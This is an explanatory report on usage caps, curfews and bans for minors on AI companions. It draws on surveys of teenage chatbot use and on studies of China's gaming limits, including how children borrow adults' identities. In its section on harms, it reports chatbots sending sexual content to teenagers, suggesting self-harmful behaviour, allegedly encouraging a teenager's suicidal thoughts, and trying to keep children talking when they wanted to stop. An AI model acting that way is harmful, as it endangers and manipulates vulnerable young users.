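# Usage Caps and Bans for Minors on AI Companions: Evidence from Gaming and Social Media Limits

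## AI companions, minors and the tools for limiting use

An AI companion is a chatbot built or used for ongoing personal or emotional conversation, often in the role of a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Character.AI and Replika are among the better-known services. Since 2025, lawmakers in several countries and some of the companies themselves have begun to limit what minors can do with AI companions. Some cap hours or block use at night, while others remove sexual or romantic behaviour or ban minors altogether. Almost no one has yet measured how these limits affect the teenagers they cover. Governments have tried similar limits on video games for well over a decade and on social media more recently, so most of the evidence about the likely effects for AI companions has to come from those limits.

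### Where a companion ends and a general chatbot begins

AI companions and general chatbots such as ChatGPT both use a language model to write a reply to whatever the user types. They differ in the character that the company gives the model. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes companions as ready-made or user-written personas (friends, romantic partners, anime figures) with distinct personalities and a highly affirming manner. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, counted an app as a companion if its maker markets it as a source of friendship, emotional support or romance, and as an "assistant" if its maker markets it as a tool for tasks and learning.

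Children often use AI assistants for personal matters, even though these products are not marketed as companions. Of the 10-to-17-year-olds in that survey who had used an assistant, half had used it for something personal, such as getting advice about their health, talking about their feelings, or just hanging out. Since 78% of all the children had used an assistant and 8% a companion, roughly 39% had taken personal matters to an ordinary chatbot, nearly five times the share who had ever used a companion app. Children went to assistants more for advice and to companions more for role play, flirting and chat, though the companion figures rest on fewer than 100 children. Among those who had talked to ChatGPT about personal things, 9% did so from the start and 35% only after using it lots of times. A child who signs up for homework help may be using the chatbot as a companion months later, with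 no clear point at which a parent or a company could have noticed the change.

A rule for companion apps is fairly easy to apply but misses most of the personal conversations. A rule for emotional conversation on any service would reach ChatGPT, but it would need a definition of emotional conversation. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe a definition that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed while China was drafting rules on human-like AI. Hong would treat a dialogue as an "emotional interaction" when the system meets two of three conditions: it has an active capability for recognising the user's emotions, the results affect its replies, and it shows a "structured empathetic style". The scope of this definition depends largely on whether a language model that picks up sadness from the wording of a message counts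 as recognising emotion. If it does, nearly every modern chatbot could qualify; otherwise, a chatbot could console a lonely child every night and fall outside the rule.

### How many minors use them

Published figures for the share of minors who have used an AI companion run from 8% to 72%, and most of the gap comes from the wording of the question. The 8% is the Australian figure for children who had ever used an app marketed as a companion. The 72% is the figure for American teenagers from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on media, as reported in Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) defined a companion for the teenagers surveyed as something they could chat with about their day, and counted ChatGPT or Claude if they used it that way.

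Other researchers avoided the argument over definitions by asking children what they do with chatbots. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked about casual conversation and emotional support for the Pew Research Center. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) includes a question about discussing feelings and personal problems. Ofcom, the communications regulator, covers Britain in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026). Two newer surveys returned to broader wording. Gallup asked young people around the world about having an AI companion, and the result reached a wide audience through Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, groups companions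 with all other chatbots.

| Survey | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues | 1,950 Australians aged 10–17, February–March 2026 | Ever used an app that its maker markets as a companion | 8% |
| Ofcom | UK children aged 8–17, published May 2026 | Used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend" | 11% |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice; for casual conversation | 12%; 16% |
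| Gallup, via Slashdot | More than 16,000 young people worldwide, published November 2026 | Said they had an AI companion | 33% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | 1,204 US children aged 9–17, March 2026 | Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US teenagers aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | Ever used an AI companion, general chatbots included | 72% |
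| Youth AI Safety Institute | 1,211 US children aged 9–17, published October 2026 | Ever used any chatbot or companion in free time | 65%; 77% of teenagers |

The evidence suggests that between one in eight and one in three teenagers have used a chatbot for company or comfort, and that far fewer have used an app made for that purpose. The 8% figure for companion apps is probably too low. Herbert and colleagues recruited children through their parents, and only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion knew about it, compared with 85% of those whose child had used an assistant. Children who hide an app from their parents may well also hide it in a survey that reached them through their parents.

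In the United States, 47% of teenagers use a chatbot or companion in their free time at least weekly. Children who had used one on the day before the Youth AI Safety Institute survey spent about an hour on it, counting every kind of chat. Common Sense Media's 2026 figures for personal conversations are much lower, with 13% of young AI users discussing feelings or problems with AI at least weekly, including 5% who do so daily. A cap of an hour or two a day would probably affect only a small group of heavy users.

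### What the limits are meant to prevent, and what they might take away

Sexual content is the harm lawmakers raise most readily. Herbert and colleagues found that 7% of Australian teenagers who had used any chatbot had received a nude or sexual image from one or had a sexual chat with one. They could not tell how many had asked for it, and they point out that some exploration of this kind is a normal part of growing up.

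Encouragement of self-harm is rarer but much more serious. After a Florida teenager killed himself, his mother sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that he had become deeply attached to an AI character that subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Singer and Sheehan report that the parties have settled. Lawsuits like this one don't show how common the problem is. In the closest survey measure, 4% of Australian users said a chatbot had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body, a description that could cover anything from skipping meals to cutting.

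Another concern is emotional dependence. Of American children who use AI, 11% agreed that it sometimes understands them better than most people do, as did 25% of those who had discussed their feelings with it. Among daily users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media cautions that one survey can't show whether AI makes children lonely or lonely children turn to AI. Both could easily be true. A ban would help in the first case but might take away a comfort in the second.

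Caps and curfews most directly address lost sleep and lost time, but the evidence specific to companions is thinnest on these harms. Some apps do seem to encourage longer use, since 8% of Australian users said a chatbot had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop. But an hour of chat is little compared with the roughly eight hours a typical American teenager spends on screens for entertainment each day. The greater concern is chat late at night, when it can cut into sleep.

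Young users report benefits too. In Australia, 58% of those who had used any chatbot said it had made them feel happy or excited at least some of the time, and 45% had felt liked, valued or accepted. Some used it to ask about something private or embarrassing (12%) or to talk without being judged (10%). ConnectSafely's *1 in 3 Teens Are Using AI Companions for Social Interaction* reports that 39% of teenagers in the 2025 American survey practised social skills with AI that they then used in real life. These are self-reports, and nobody has checked whether the practice works. Still, the children most drawn to companion apps are often those with the least support elsewhere, and any limit will affect them first, whether it helps or harms them. In the Australian survey, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion app, as had 27% of the 96 teenagers who described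 themselves as gay, bisexual, queer or still working it out.

### The tools

Three of the tools restrict when or how long people can use a service. A **usage cap** limits time per day or week, such as the two hours a day that Character.AI briefly allowed under-18s before it banned them from open-ended chat. To work, a cap must count a person's minutes across devices and accounts. A **curfew** blocks use during set hours, usually at night. For about a decade from 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. A curfew needs little more than a clock and a way to log people out. A **default limit** is a cap or curfew that is switched on from the start but that the user or a parent can change, so its effect depends on people leaving it in place. TikTok, for example, sets a default of 60 minutes a day for teenagers, who can continue by entering a passcode.

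The other two tools restrict features or access rather than time. A **feature ban** lets minors use a service but withholds specified functions or behaviours from them. Since March 2026, for instance, Australian codes have required AI services to keep sexually explicit and self-harm material from children. The company has to recognise forbidden material during a live conversation, where a crude filter will miss some of it and also block a sensible question about contraception. An **access ban** keeps people below a set age off a service altogether. Australia has tried to do this since December 2025 by barring under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms. In research on social media for the UK government, the British polling firm Savanta similarly sorted restrictions into blanket, platform-based, feature-level and time-based types.

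Unless a company applies these limits to adults too, each of them depends on knowing who is a minor. Methods for establishing this, known as age assurance, include asking for a date of birth, checking an identity document, and using software to estimate age from a face or behaviour. Companies have mostly relied on asking. eSafety examined four companion services and found no meaningful age checks on any of them. The services mainly relied on users to declare their own age. The popular general chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet Youth AI Safety Institute found that 36% of American nine-year-olds use one. Stronger checks also produce errors, since age-estimation software will treat some adults as children and some children as adults. China's draft rules would have services switch a user to a "minor mode" on suspicion alone, with a channel for appeals.

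### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to every tool. Did companies apply the rule, and did minors keep to it (compliance)? How many minors got round it, for example by using an adult's account (circumvention)? What did minors do with the time they no longer spent on the service (displacement)? Did their sleep, mood, schoolwork or friendships improve?

A fall in recorded minutes, which companies and governments like to cite, shows only that minors' accounts are complying with a cap. Suppose a companion service caps minors at an hour a day, and the average on their accounts drops from 100 minutes to 55. One girl now spends her second hour on her brother's account, which the service lists as an adult's. A boy has moved to a service that the rule does not cover or that ignores it, and he may be talking to something worse. Another girl has gone to bed. All three look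 the same in the company's records, but only the girl who went to bed benefited as the rule intended. To tell them apart, researchers have to follow the children across services and ask how they are doing.

Sleep or mood may change for reasons unrelated to a ban, so researchers usually use a method that economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose a country bans AI companions for under-16s, and 15-year-olds go from 7.0 to 7.4 hours of sleep a night while 17-year-olds, who are not covered, go from 6.8 to 7.0. Difference-in-differences subtracts the 17-year-olds' 0.2-hour gain from the 15-year-olds' 0.4-hour gain and attributes the remaining 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, to the ban. This is right only if both groups would have gained the same amount without the ban. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers check whether sleep was changing by similar amounts in both groups in the years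 before the ban.

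## China's gaming limits: playing time, grades and wellbeing

China has limited minors' gaming more strictly than any other country. It has capped under-18s' time on online games since November 2019, and since September 2021 it has allowed them only three hours in an ordinary week. Companies have to check players' ages against identity numbers, which is a much stronger test than asking users their age.

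Two of the main studies of these limits seem to contradict each other, but both are probably right. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) found no fall in heavy play across about 2.4 billion game profiles. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026, Journal of Development Economics) found that minors' gaming and internet use fell sharply.

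### The rules and their enforcement

The 2019 rules combined a usage cap with a curfew. Minors could play for an hour and a half a day, or three hours on a public holiday, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. This allowed them ten and a half hours in an ordinary week. The National Press and Publication Administration, China's games regulator, tightened the rules from 1 September 2021. Under-18s may now play only between 8 p.m. and 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays (Michigan Public, 2021). A spokesperson for the regulator said the aim was to protect minors' physical and mental health (quoted in World Economic Forum, *What are the new video gaming restrictions for young people in China?*, 2021).

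The limits cover online games on phones, computers and consoles, but not offline games. An official quoted on gov.cn, the government's website, said parents and children could decide for themselves how long to spend on other games. The limits affect about 107 million young gamers, according to Wang's 2025 working paper, an earlier and longer version of the article.

Enforcement begins when a player opens an account and has to give a real name and an identity number, usually from a resident identity card. The company checks these against a national verification system. An official told Zhengzhou Daily (2021) that the regulator had connected every licensed game in operation to this system by August 2021. If the number belongs to someone under 18, the game allows logins only during the permitted hours and logs the player out automatically when the time runs out. Guest accounts, which let people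 try a game before registering, give only limited access.

The regulator has plenty of leverage over companies because no game can legally go on sale in China without a licence, and the government has repeatedly stopped issuing new ones for a time. In 2020 the regulator checked more than 10,000 games and admonished more than 50 companies, according to gov.cn. But the identity check can't establish that the adult a number belongs to is the one playing, so a child with a parent's number can often get in.

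The switch to fixed hours did close another gap. Under the 2019 rules, each company counted minutes only on its own games, so a child could in principle use up 90 minutes with one company and carry on with another. With a single permitted hour, companies don't need to count minutes. All minors also share the same hour, and Wang cites reports that friends now play together in that hour more easily than before.

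### Playing time

Zendle and colleagues used records from Unity Technologies, whose software many developers use to build games, mostly for phones. Many of these games send Unity a daily log of how long each player has played. The study's logs covered about seven billion hours of play in China, on more than a million games, in the 11 weeks before and the 11 weeks after the first cap took effect on 1 November 2019. The researchers ended the study period in mid-January 2020 so that the pandemic would not distort the figures.

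They counted a profile's play as heavy in any week when it logged at least four hours a day on at least six days. Researchers disagree about how much gaming is too much, and this threshold is one of the higher ones in use. Clinicians in earlier research had suggested that playing more than four hours a day might be a sign of a problem. A minor who kept to the new cap could not have reached the study's threshold on any one game.

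On average, 0.77% of profiles played heavily in a week before the cap and 0.88% in a week after it. Zendle and colleagues divided the odds of heavy play after the rule by the odds before it, which gave an odds ratio of 1.14. Before downloading the data, they had publicly registered a threshold of 2.0, meaning they would treat a change as large enough to matter only if the odds doubled or halved. They therefore report that they found no reduction in heavy play, but don't claim that the cap increased it.

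Their other checks supported the same conclusion. Average play rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours per profile per week. Heavy play rose more in several countries without such a rule, including Belgium, Poland and Sweden, than it did in China, so the Chinese rise was not unusual. The number of new accounts fell slightly, so there was no sign that minors were opening extra ones. The researchers also followed 10,000 profiles that were active in all 22 weeks, and kept those that seemed to move abroad after the rule, because switching to a VPN (software that hides a user's location) would make a player appear to have moved. The odds of heavy play in this group were 1.25 times higher once the cap was in force. At a reviewer's suggestion, they repeated the main analysis around the stricter rule of September 2021 and found that heavy play rose again, from 0.44% to 0.59% of profiles.

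The largest weakness of the study is that Unity's records carry no ages. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that a rise among adults could have masked a fall among minors, but still think their result is "most plausibly explained by an ineffective policy". That seems too confident, because the test would probably have missed even perfect compliance by minors. The games company Tencent reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of the playing time on its games in China in September 2020. If 6% of Unity's profiles belonged to minors, who played heavily as often as adults did, and all of them had given up heavy play on 1 November, the overall share of heavy play would have gone from 0.77% to 0.72%, a much smaller change than the swings from one week to another. To reach the threshold of 2.0, heavy play would have had to fall to about 0.39%, which was possible only if minors did around half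 of all the heavy playing in the country. Tencent's figure comes from a time when the cap already applied, so the share of minors may have been higher before it, but hardly that high.

The records also come mainly from small developers, which Zendle and colleagues suggest may find it hardest to check identities. Large companies, which have more staff to do the checks and more to fear from the regulator, make up little of the sample. Each profile also covers one player in one game, so a boy who spends two hours a day on each of three games appears in the data as three moderate players.

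Surveys of minors avoid the problem of missing ages, but many have no comparison group. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, surveyed 459 rural adolescents, aged 14 on average, in September 2021, March 2022 and September 2022. Among the 151 who scored high on a smartphone addiction questionnaire in the first survey, weekly play on phone games fell from 3.52 to 2.63 hours over the year. Among the other 308, it fell from 2.71 to 2.36 hours. The researchers concluded that the policies had cut playing time by a meaningful amount.

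The study can't support that conclusion on its own. The stricter rule took effect on 1 September 2021, before the first survey, so the study has no earlier figure against which to measure a fall. It also has no comparison group, so the rule's effect can't be separated from the effects of anything else that happened in the year, including the children getting older.

The drop in the high-scoring group is also hard to interpret because of regression to the mean. Children's questionnaire answers vary from month to month, so a group picked for its high scores will include some children who were going through an unusually heavy spell. Most of them will score closer to average next time, even without a change in policy. The addiction scores fit this pattern, with the high group's average falling from 41 to 30 and the low group's rising from 20 to 21. Taking all 459 children together removes most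 of this distortion. Their average play fell by roughly half an hour a week, from about 2.98 to 2.45 hours.

The time of year can mislead researchers as well. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Potential effects of a gaming restriction policy on problematic use*, surveyed 546 Chinese students in the summer vacation, in term and in the winter vacation. Time on the internet fell in term and partly recovered in the winter. A survey that began in the holidays and ended in term would therefore find a fall with or without a gaming rule. (The first and last surveys by Yang and colleagues both date from September, so the calendar matters less there.)

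Wang dealt with most of these problems by using difference-in-differences to compare 16- and 17-year-olds with students aged 18 and 19, who were just too old for the rule. The data come from the China Family Panel Studies, a national survey that Peking University runs every two years. Interviewers questioned people in 2020, when the 90-minute cap applied, and again in 2022, under the three-hour weekly limit. The result measures the effect of tightening a cap, since minors already had one in 2020.

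In the 2025 working paper, the tighter rule cut high school students' internet use by an estimated 56 minutes a day, about a fifth of the 2020 average of 259 minutes. The share who played online games fell by about 11 percentage points, and the share who played every day fell by 8 or 9 points, though the evidence for the fall in daily play is weaker. When Wang included young people who were not in high school, internet use fell by only 42 minutes a day, and the fall in the share who played was too small to distinguish from zero.

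These estimates describe a gap between two age groups, and most of the gap in internet time opened because the older students went online more. The working paper's averages for high school students, before any adjustment, show how this happened:

| | Ages 16–17, 2020 | Ages 16–17, 2022 | Ages 18–19, 2020 | Ages 18–19, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet use, minutes a day | 256 | 237 | 272 | 328 |
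| Played online games | 59% | 60% | 57% | 63% |
| Played every day | 23% | 19% | 25% | 26% |
| Study, hours a day | 8.51 | 8.41 | 8.78 | 8.75 |
| Sleep, hours a night | 7.67 | 7.42 | 7.71 | 7.75 |
| Self-rated health, 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.94 | 3.68 | 3.87 |

The 16- and 17-year-olds cut their internet use by only 19 minutes, while the older students increased theirs by 56, a raw gap of about 75 minutes. Wang's figure is lower because the model compares percentage changes and adjusts for gender, family background and province. Attributing the whole gap to the rule assumes that the younger students' use would otherwise have risen like the older students'. That is plausible because the two groups attend the same schools and their internet use moved in parallel in earlier rounds of the survey. The assumption is harder to check for gaming because interviewers did not ask about online games before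 2020.

The raw share of minors who played at all did not fall. The 11-point drop appears only after adjustment, probably because the 2022 sample of 16- and 17-year-olds contained more boys (53%, up from 45%) and the sample of older students contained fewer. Almost one in five of the younger students still said they played every day, when the rule allowed online play on three days of an ordinary week. Wang's working paper described compliance as high, but the published article calls it "substantial but incomplete", which fits the figures better.

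Two other problems could bias the estimate in opposite directions. In boarding schools, 18-year-olds were also less likely to play daily after 2021, although the rule did not cover them, perhaps because the younger friends they played with had stopped. This change in the comparison group makes the estimate too small. The estimate would be too large if minors became less willing to tell interviewers how much time they spent online after the government's crackdown on gaming. Wang considers both possibilities but can't settle how much either matters. Internet use fell by about 89 minutes a day in homes with four people or fewer, with no detectable cut in larger homes. Smaller families may supervise more closely or have fewer adult accounts to borrow.

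Minors can have cut their playing time even though heavy play across Unity's games did not fall. One reason is that Wang looked only at young people, whereas adults make up most of the profiles in the Unity data. The two studies also measured different kinds of play. A 16-year-old who gives up 40 minutes a day on a big company's game lowers the average in Wang's survey, but was never a heavy player by Unity's measure and may not appear in its records. If the same teenager then moves to a small game that does not check identities and plays it for less time, Unity's records show a rise in play even though the teenager's total has fallen. Zendle and colleagues raise this possibility, but cautiously, because the rise they saw was so small.

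The two studies also centre on different rules. The 2019 cap had less playing time to cut, since only 24% of minors were playing mobile games for more than 90 minutes on a weekday that year, but it does seem to have had some effect. In *Digital Distractions with Peer Influence*, Barwick, Chen and colleagues (2025) used phone company records for 6,430 students at a university in southern China. The cap covered only 8% of the students, but many had younger friends from before college. Once the cap came in, students with more underage friends reduced their own app use more, as one would expect if those friends had stopped coming online to play. The effect faded after about seven months, which the researchers attributed to the friends turning 18. The evidence comes from logged use rather than survey answers, so the effect is hard to attribute to under-reporting.

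The 2021 rule cut the hours minors were allowed to play by more than two-thirds, and the evidence that it reduced their gaming is stronger than for the earlier limit. According to a 2022 report that Wang cites, the share of minors playing less than three hours a week, or not at all, rose from 68% to 75% after the rule took full effect. About a quarter still played at least three hours, the legal limit in an ordinary week.

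### Study time and grades

When the regulator tightened the rules in 2021, one reason it gave was parents' complaints that gaming was damaging their children's schoolwork. But Wang found no detectable short-run improvement in academic performance and no clear evidence that students studied more.

The working paper may have missed real effects on study time and grades. It estimates that weekday study time rose by about 14 minutes a day, but the margin of error includes both a fall of half an hour and a rise of an hour. Its survey measured grades by asking students to place themselves on a five-point scale within their class, which is too crude to pick up a modest improvement. Barwick and colleagues calculated that an extra 108 hours of app use a month lowered their college students' grades by about a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far scores spread around the average).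 A cut of 56 minutes a day is roughly a quarter of that amount of use. If high school students responded in the same way, their grades would rise by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to detect in a survey of about 1,000 students.

For a more precise measure, Wang used a mock university entrance exam that 19,203 final-year students sat in the city of Binzhou on 17 January 2022. The education bureau's records contain exact birthdates, which allow a regression kink design. Students who were still 17 on the day of the exam had spent the whole autumn term under the new limits. Those who had turned 18 a week earlier had been exempt for a week, and those who had turned 18 in September had been exempt for most of the term. If unrestricted gaming harms exam results, students just over 18 should do worse the longer they have been exempt, so a line that plots scores against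 age should bend downwards at 18.

The simplest version of the analysis finds such a bend, which implies that a full term without limits lowers scores by about 0.11 standard deviations, close to the figure one would expect from the college students. But when Wang applies the methods that statisticians developed for this design, the bend is mostly within the margin of error, and under one choice of settings it turns upwards. The estimates for the one county with high internet coverage were more strongly negative but very uncertain. The published article concludes that there were "no robust effects on exam outcomes". These students were also a few months from the most important exam of their school careers, so many may have had little time for games whatever the law allowed.

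A chinascience newsletter, *Screen time, test scores, and state control*, said that adolescents had redirected gaming hours into study, with test scores "rising notably among affected students", but Wang reports neither result.

If the cut in gaming was real, the survey does not show where the time went. It found no detectable increase in exercise, reading, online study or short videos, although other researchers have found that some minors did switch to short videos. Wang suspects that much of the time went into offline leisure that the interviewers did not ask about. The students may also have had little room for more schoolwork, as they already reported studying for more than eight hours a day.

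Barwick and colleagues estimated what would happen if China extended the three-hour weekly cap to college students, who have more control over their timetables. In about a third of the months in their records, students played more than the cap would allow. Average gaming would fall from 12.1 hours a month to 8, and then to about 7.65 as students who played less led their roommates to play less too. From the link between gaming and pay in their data, they calculated that starting wages would rise by 0.9%, about half of what an extra year of work experience adds in developing countries. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it assumes that every student would keep to the cap. College students would be harder to police than schoolchildren because they have adult identity numbers that they could lend to others.

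### Sleep and wellbeing

In Wang's data, the limits did not help minors sleep longer. The 16- and 17-year-olds slept a little less in 2022 than in 2020, and the older students slept a little more. In the working paper, Wang estimates the loss at about three minutes a night and calls it trivial, but the averages in the table above imply closer to 17 minutes. Neither figure is firm, because the result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes Wang tested. Either way, it does not support the idea that a strict gaming cap sends teenagers to bed earlier. Earlier rules had already barred minors from online games after 10 p.m., so the tighter limits had little late-night play left to remove.

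There was no clear gain in physical health either. Wang's estimate for self-rated health is negative, but the table shows that the minors' ratings hardly changed. The older students' ratings rose from an unusually low point in 2020, which is enough to make the minors look worse by comparison. Both surveys took place during the pandemic, which may have affected students in their last year of school quite differently from those a year or two below.

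The evidence on mental wellbeing is slightly worrying. After the 2021 rule, minors reported less happiness, life satisfaction and enjoyment than older students, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Sadness and loneliness also tended to rise, but those increases could easily be due to chance. The published article is worded more cautiously than the working paper and reports "suggestive indications of reduced mental well-being". Wang thinks that losing a favourite pastime may have left some students bored, frustrated or stressed. That would make sense for games in particular, since the most popular ones are played in teams, so the limits also cut into time with friends.

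The other surveys add little on this question. Yang and colleagues measured social anxiety three times over the year, and it barely changed in either group of children. Chen and colleagues found that students with more severe problematic internet use were also more distressed, especially when both were measured at the same time. As with loneliness and AI use, this link can't show which causes which.

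All of this wellbeing evidence comes from the first year or so of the stricter rule and from teenagers who were 11 or older when it began. Most of them had been playing for years. In the rural survey, more than half of the children had first played a phone game between the third and sixth grades. Wang points out that the limits might do more good for children who are subject to them before they develop a gaming habit. A child who was eight in September 2021 will not turn 16, the youngest age Wang studied, until 2029.

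## China's gaming limits: borrowed accounts and the shift to short video

The identity check on China's online games stops only minors who register as themselves. Estimates of how many borrow someone else's identity range from 14% to 77%.

### Heavy players after the 2021 rule

In December 2021, three months after the stricter rule began, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 430 pupils who said they had been playing online games for at least two hours a day, as reported in *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*. The pupils were about 13 on average, 69% were boys, and before the rule they had typically played for three and a half hours a day. The researchers asked what they did when they wanted to play but the limits prevented it, and pupils could choose several answers.

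| What heavy players did when they could not play | Share |
|---|---|
| Used a family member's identity | 14% |
| Rented an account | 3% |
| Played other games without limits | 23% |
| Watched live streams of games | 20% |
| Watched short videos | 59% |
| Watched anime or TV series | 51% |
| Listened to music | 45% |
| Went out with family or friends | 38% |
| Played sport | 36% |
| Slept | 32% |
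| Read online novels | 20% |
| Took up a hobby such as chess or dance | 19% |

Studying was also among the answers, but the paper reports it as both 41% and 117 pupils, and 117 pupils would be 27%.

Zhou and colleagues report that 84.7% of pupils complied. They inferred this by counting everyone who ticked neither of the first two answers in the table, which probably overstates compliance. A girl who was already playing on her mother's account in August 2021 would never have run into the limits, so she might have ticked neither. Of the 430 pupils, 105 said they did not feel restricted, which is odd for children whose play had just been cut from hours a day to one hour on three evenings a week. Only 20 of the 105 admitted breaking the rule. If the other 85 were also on adults' accounts, the share of rule-breakers would be 35% instead of 15%. Some of them had surely lost interest in games,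 so the true figure is probably in between.

Rural pupils were nearly twice as likely as urban pupils to break the rule (21% vs. 11%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that rural parents supervise internet use less and that villages offer children less to do. Pupils who broke the rule had been playing more beforehand, about 265 minutes a day compared with 201 for those who followed it. Children whose parents often interrupted family time to use a phone or television were also more likely to break it. Girls were more likely than boys to turn to short video (72% vs. 54%), and pupils without a steady hobby were more likely to do so than those with one.

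The researchers recruited a convenience sample through teachers they knew, who told 2,846 pupils about the study in class and their parents in chat groups. Those who were interested filled in the questionnaire. Because pupils heard about the survey from teachers and parents, they had good reason to hide their use of a borrowed identity. The researchers also had no record of the pupils' habits before the rule and no comparison group. The 59% is therefore the share who sometimes watched short videos when they could not play, and many of them would have been watching already. The paper's claim that the policy "led to increased short video use" goes beyond this evidence.

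Wang found no shift to short video among high school students, but the survey could easily have missed one. It asked only whether students watched short videos and whether they did so daily. In 2020, 82% already watched them and 51% watched every day, so a student who went from half an hour a day to two hours would not have changed the figures.

### How many minors borrow an identity

佟 (2024) gives a much higher estimate in *县域未成年人网络消费调研报告*, a survey of how minors in China's small towns and villages spend time and money online. The author, a 17-year-old intern at a legal-aid centre for young people in Beijing, collected questionnaires from 1,108 pupils in four provinces and tried to persuade teachers to leave the room. She or he found that 77% had registered for games under someone else's identity, most commonly a parent's (57%), followed by a grandparent's (13%). The other 23% did not play,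 played only games without an identity check, or had registered as themselves. In follow-up interviews, only five of 92 players had used their own identity. Of the 81 who had borrowed a relative's, 72 said the relative did not know.

Wang's 2025 working paper reports that about one-third of minors used a parent's account to get around the login check. It attributes this figure to "parental and student reports" but gives no reference. The figure may come from a 2023 survey of mobile gaming addiction listed in the bibliography, by the China Youth and Children Research Center and a Tencent platform for protecting young players, but the paper doesn't connect the two. It is hard to give the figure much weight without knowing who answered and what they were asked.

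The difference between 14% and 77% is easier to explain. 佟 asked whose identity the account was registered under, so a boy who has played on his grandfather's account for years is counted even if he no longer thinks of it as a way around the limits. Zhou and colleagues asked what pupils did when the limits stopped them, which could miss him. Their survey also came three months after the rule, while the county survey came almost three years after it, when children had had more time to learn workarounds from one another. The county pupils probably also had less supervision than most, since nearly half had parents who had been away for work for more than a month in the past year.

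Neither sample represents Chinese minors as a whole. The 14% is probably too low even for the heavy players in that sample, and the 77% is probably too high for minors nationwide. Even the low figure is a problem for the policy, because the heaviest players, whom the government most wanted to reach, were the most likely to evade the limits.

Children who play under a borrowed identity avoid both the curfew and the time cap. One boy told 佟 that his strict parents kept him from gaming during the day, so he played from ten at night until two or three in the morning. Across the interviews, parents' strictness seemed to affect when children played more than how long they played.

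### What app sales can and cannot show

Sales figures do not depend on children reporting their play honestly. A separate working paper, Wang's *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, used estimates of iPhone app downloads and revenue in China from the data firm Qimai, which models them partly from Apple's published rankings. Wang took the 1,500 apps that earned the most just before the 2021 rule, kept the 791 that stayed active throughout, and compared games with other apps from May 2021 to March 2022. Wang used revenue to approximate the number of active users, which assumes that the average user's spending does not change.

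| Type of app | Change in revenue relative to comparison apps | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Games rated 4+ | +9% | No |
| Games rated 9+ | −12% | Yes |
| Games rated 12+ | −3% | No |
| Games rated 17+ | +8% | Borderline |
| Books | +23% | Yes |
| Social media | +11% | No |
| Entertainment | +9% | No |
| Education | −17% | Yes |

Wang writes in the summary that gaming fell while use of social media and e-books rose, but these estimates show a clear fall in only one group of games and a clear rise only in books. Game downloads did not fall with revenue, which Wang takes to mean that existing players cut back while about as many new players joined as before. Wang also writes that game revenue fell mainly on weekdays, as expected if minors were obeying the rule, but the paper gives no estimates for this.

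The larger problem, which also weakens the Unity records, is that nobody knows how old the users were. Apple's 9+ rating describes a game's content, and adults play many such games. If minors spend in proportion to their share of playing time, as reported by Tencent, a typical game would lose only about 6% of its revenue even if every minor stopped playing. A 12% fall would require games rated 9+ to have about twice the usual share of minors, or some other cause. In the book data, an adult who takes up online novels looks the same as a 14-year-old who has given up gaming for them. A child who keeps playing and paying through a parent's account does not show up as a change.

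Much of the fall in education apps probably came from a crackdown on private tutoring that the government ordered in July 2021, weeks before the gaming rule. That November, according to *A recent regulatory storm in China*, the tutoring company New Oriental stopped teaching school subjects to children up to the ninth grade. The crackdown may have distorted the other estimates too. Wang measures books and social media against a group that includes education apps, so if education apps lost revenue, books and social media would seem to gain even if nobody used them more.

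### Face checks, account rental and minor mode

Companies turned to face recognition to check who was playing. Some games now ask for a face check when a player behaves like a minor. In 2024, according to the Chinese news site 环球网, one game popular with children began to require a face check from anyone registered as over 70, presumably because many children were using their grandparents' identities. Games with fewer young players may be less strict. Zheng Ning, a law scholar interviewed by the site, said that companies have heavy privacy duties when they handle face data, so they prefer to use it for payments. As a result, playing time is less closely controlled than spending. Children can also get past a face check if a relative completes it for them, knowingly or not.

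Even the safeguard on spending has gaps. A vice-president of the Beijing Internet Court said that lawsuits in which minors sought refunds from games companies rose from 43 in 2023 to 296 in the first quarter of 2024. The rise does not prove that more children were getting past the safeguard, because families may have become more aware that they can sue.

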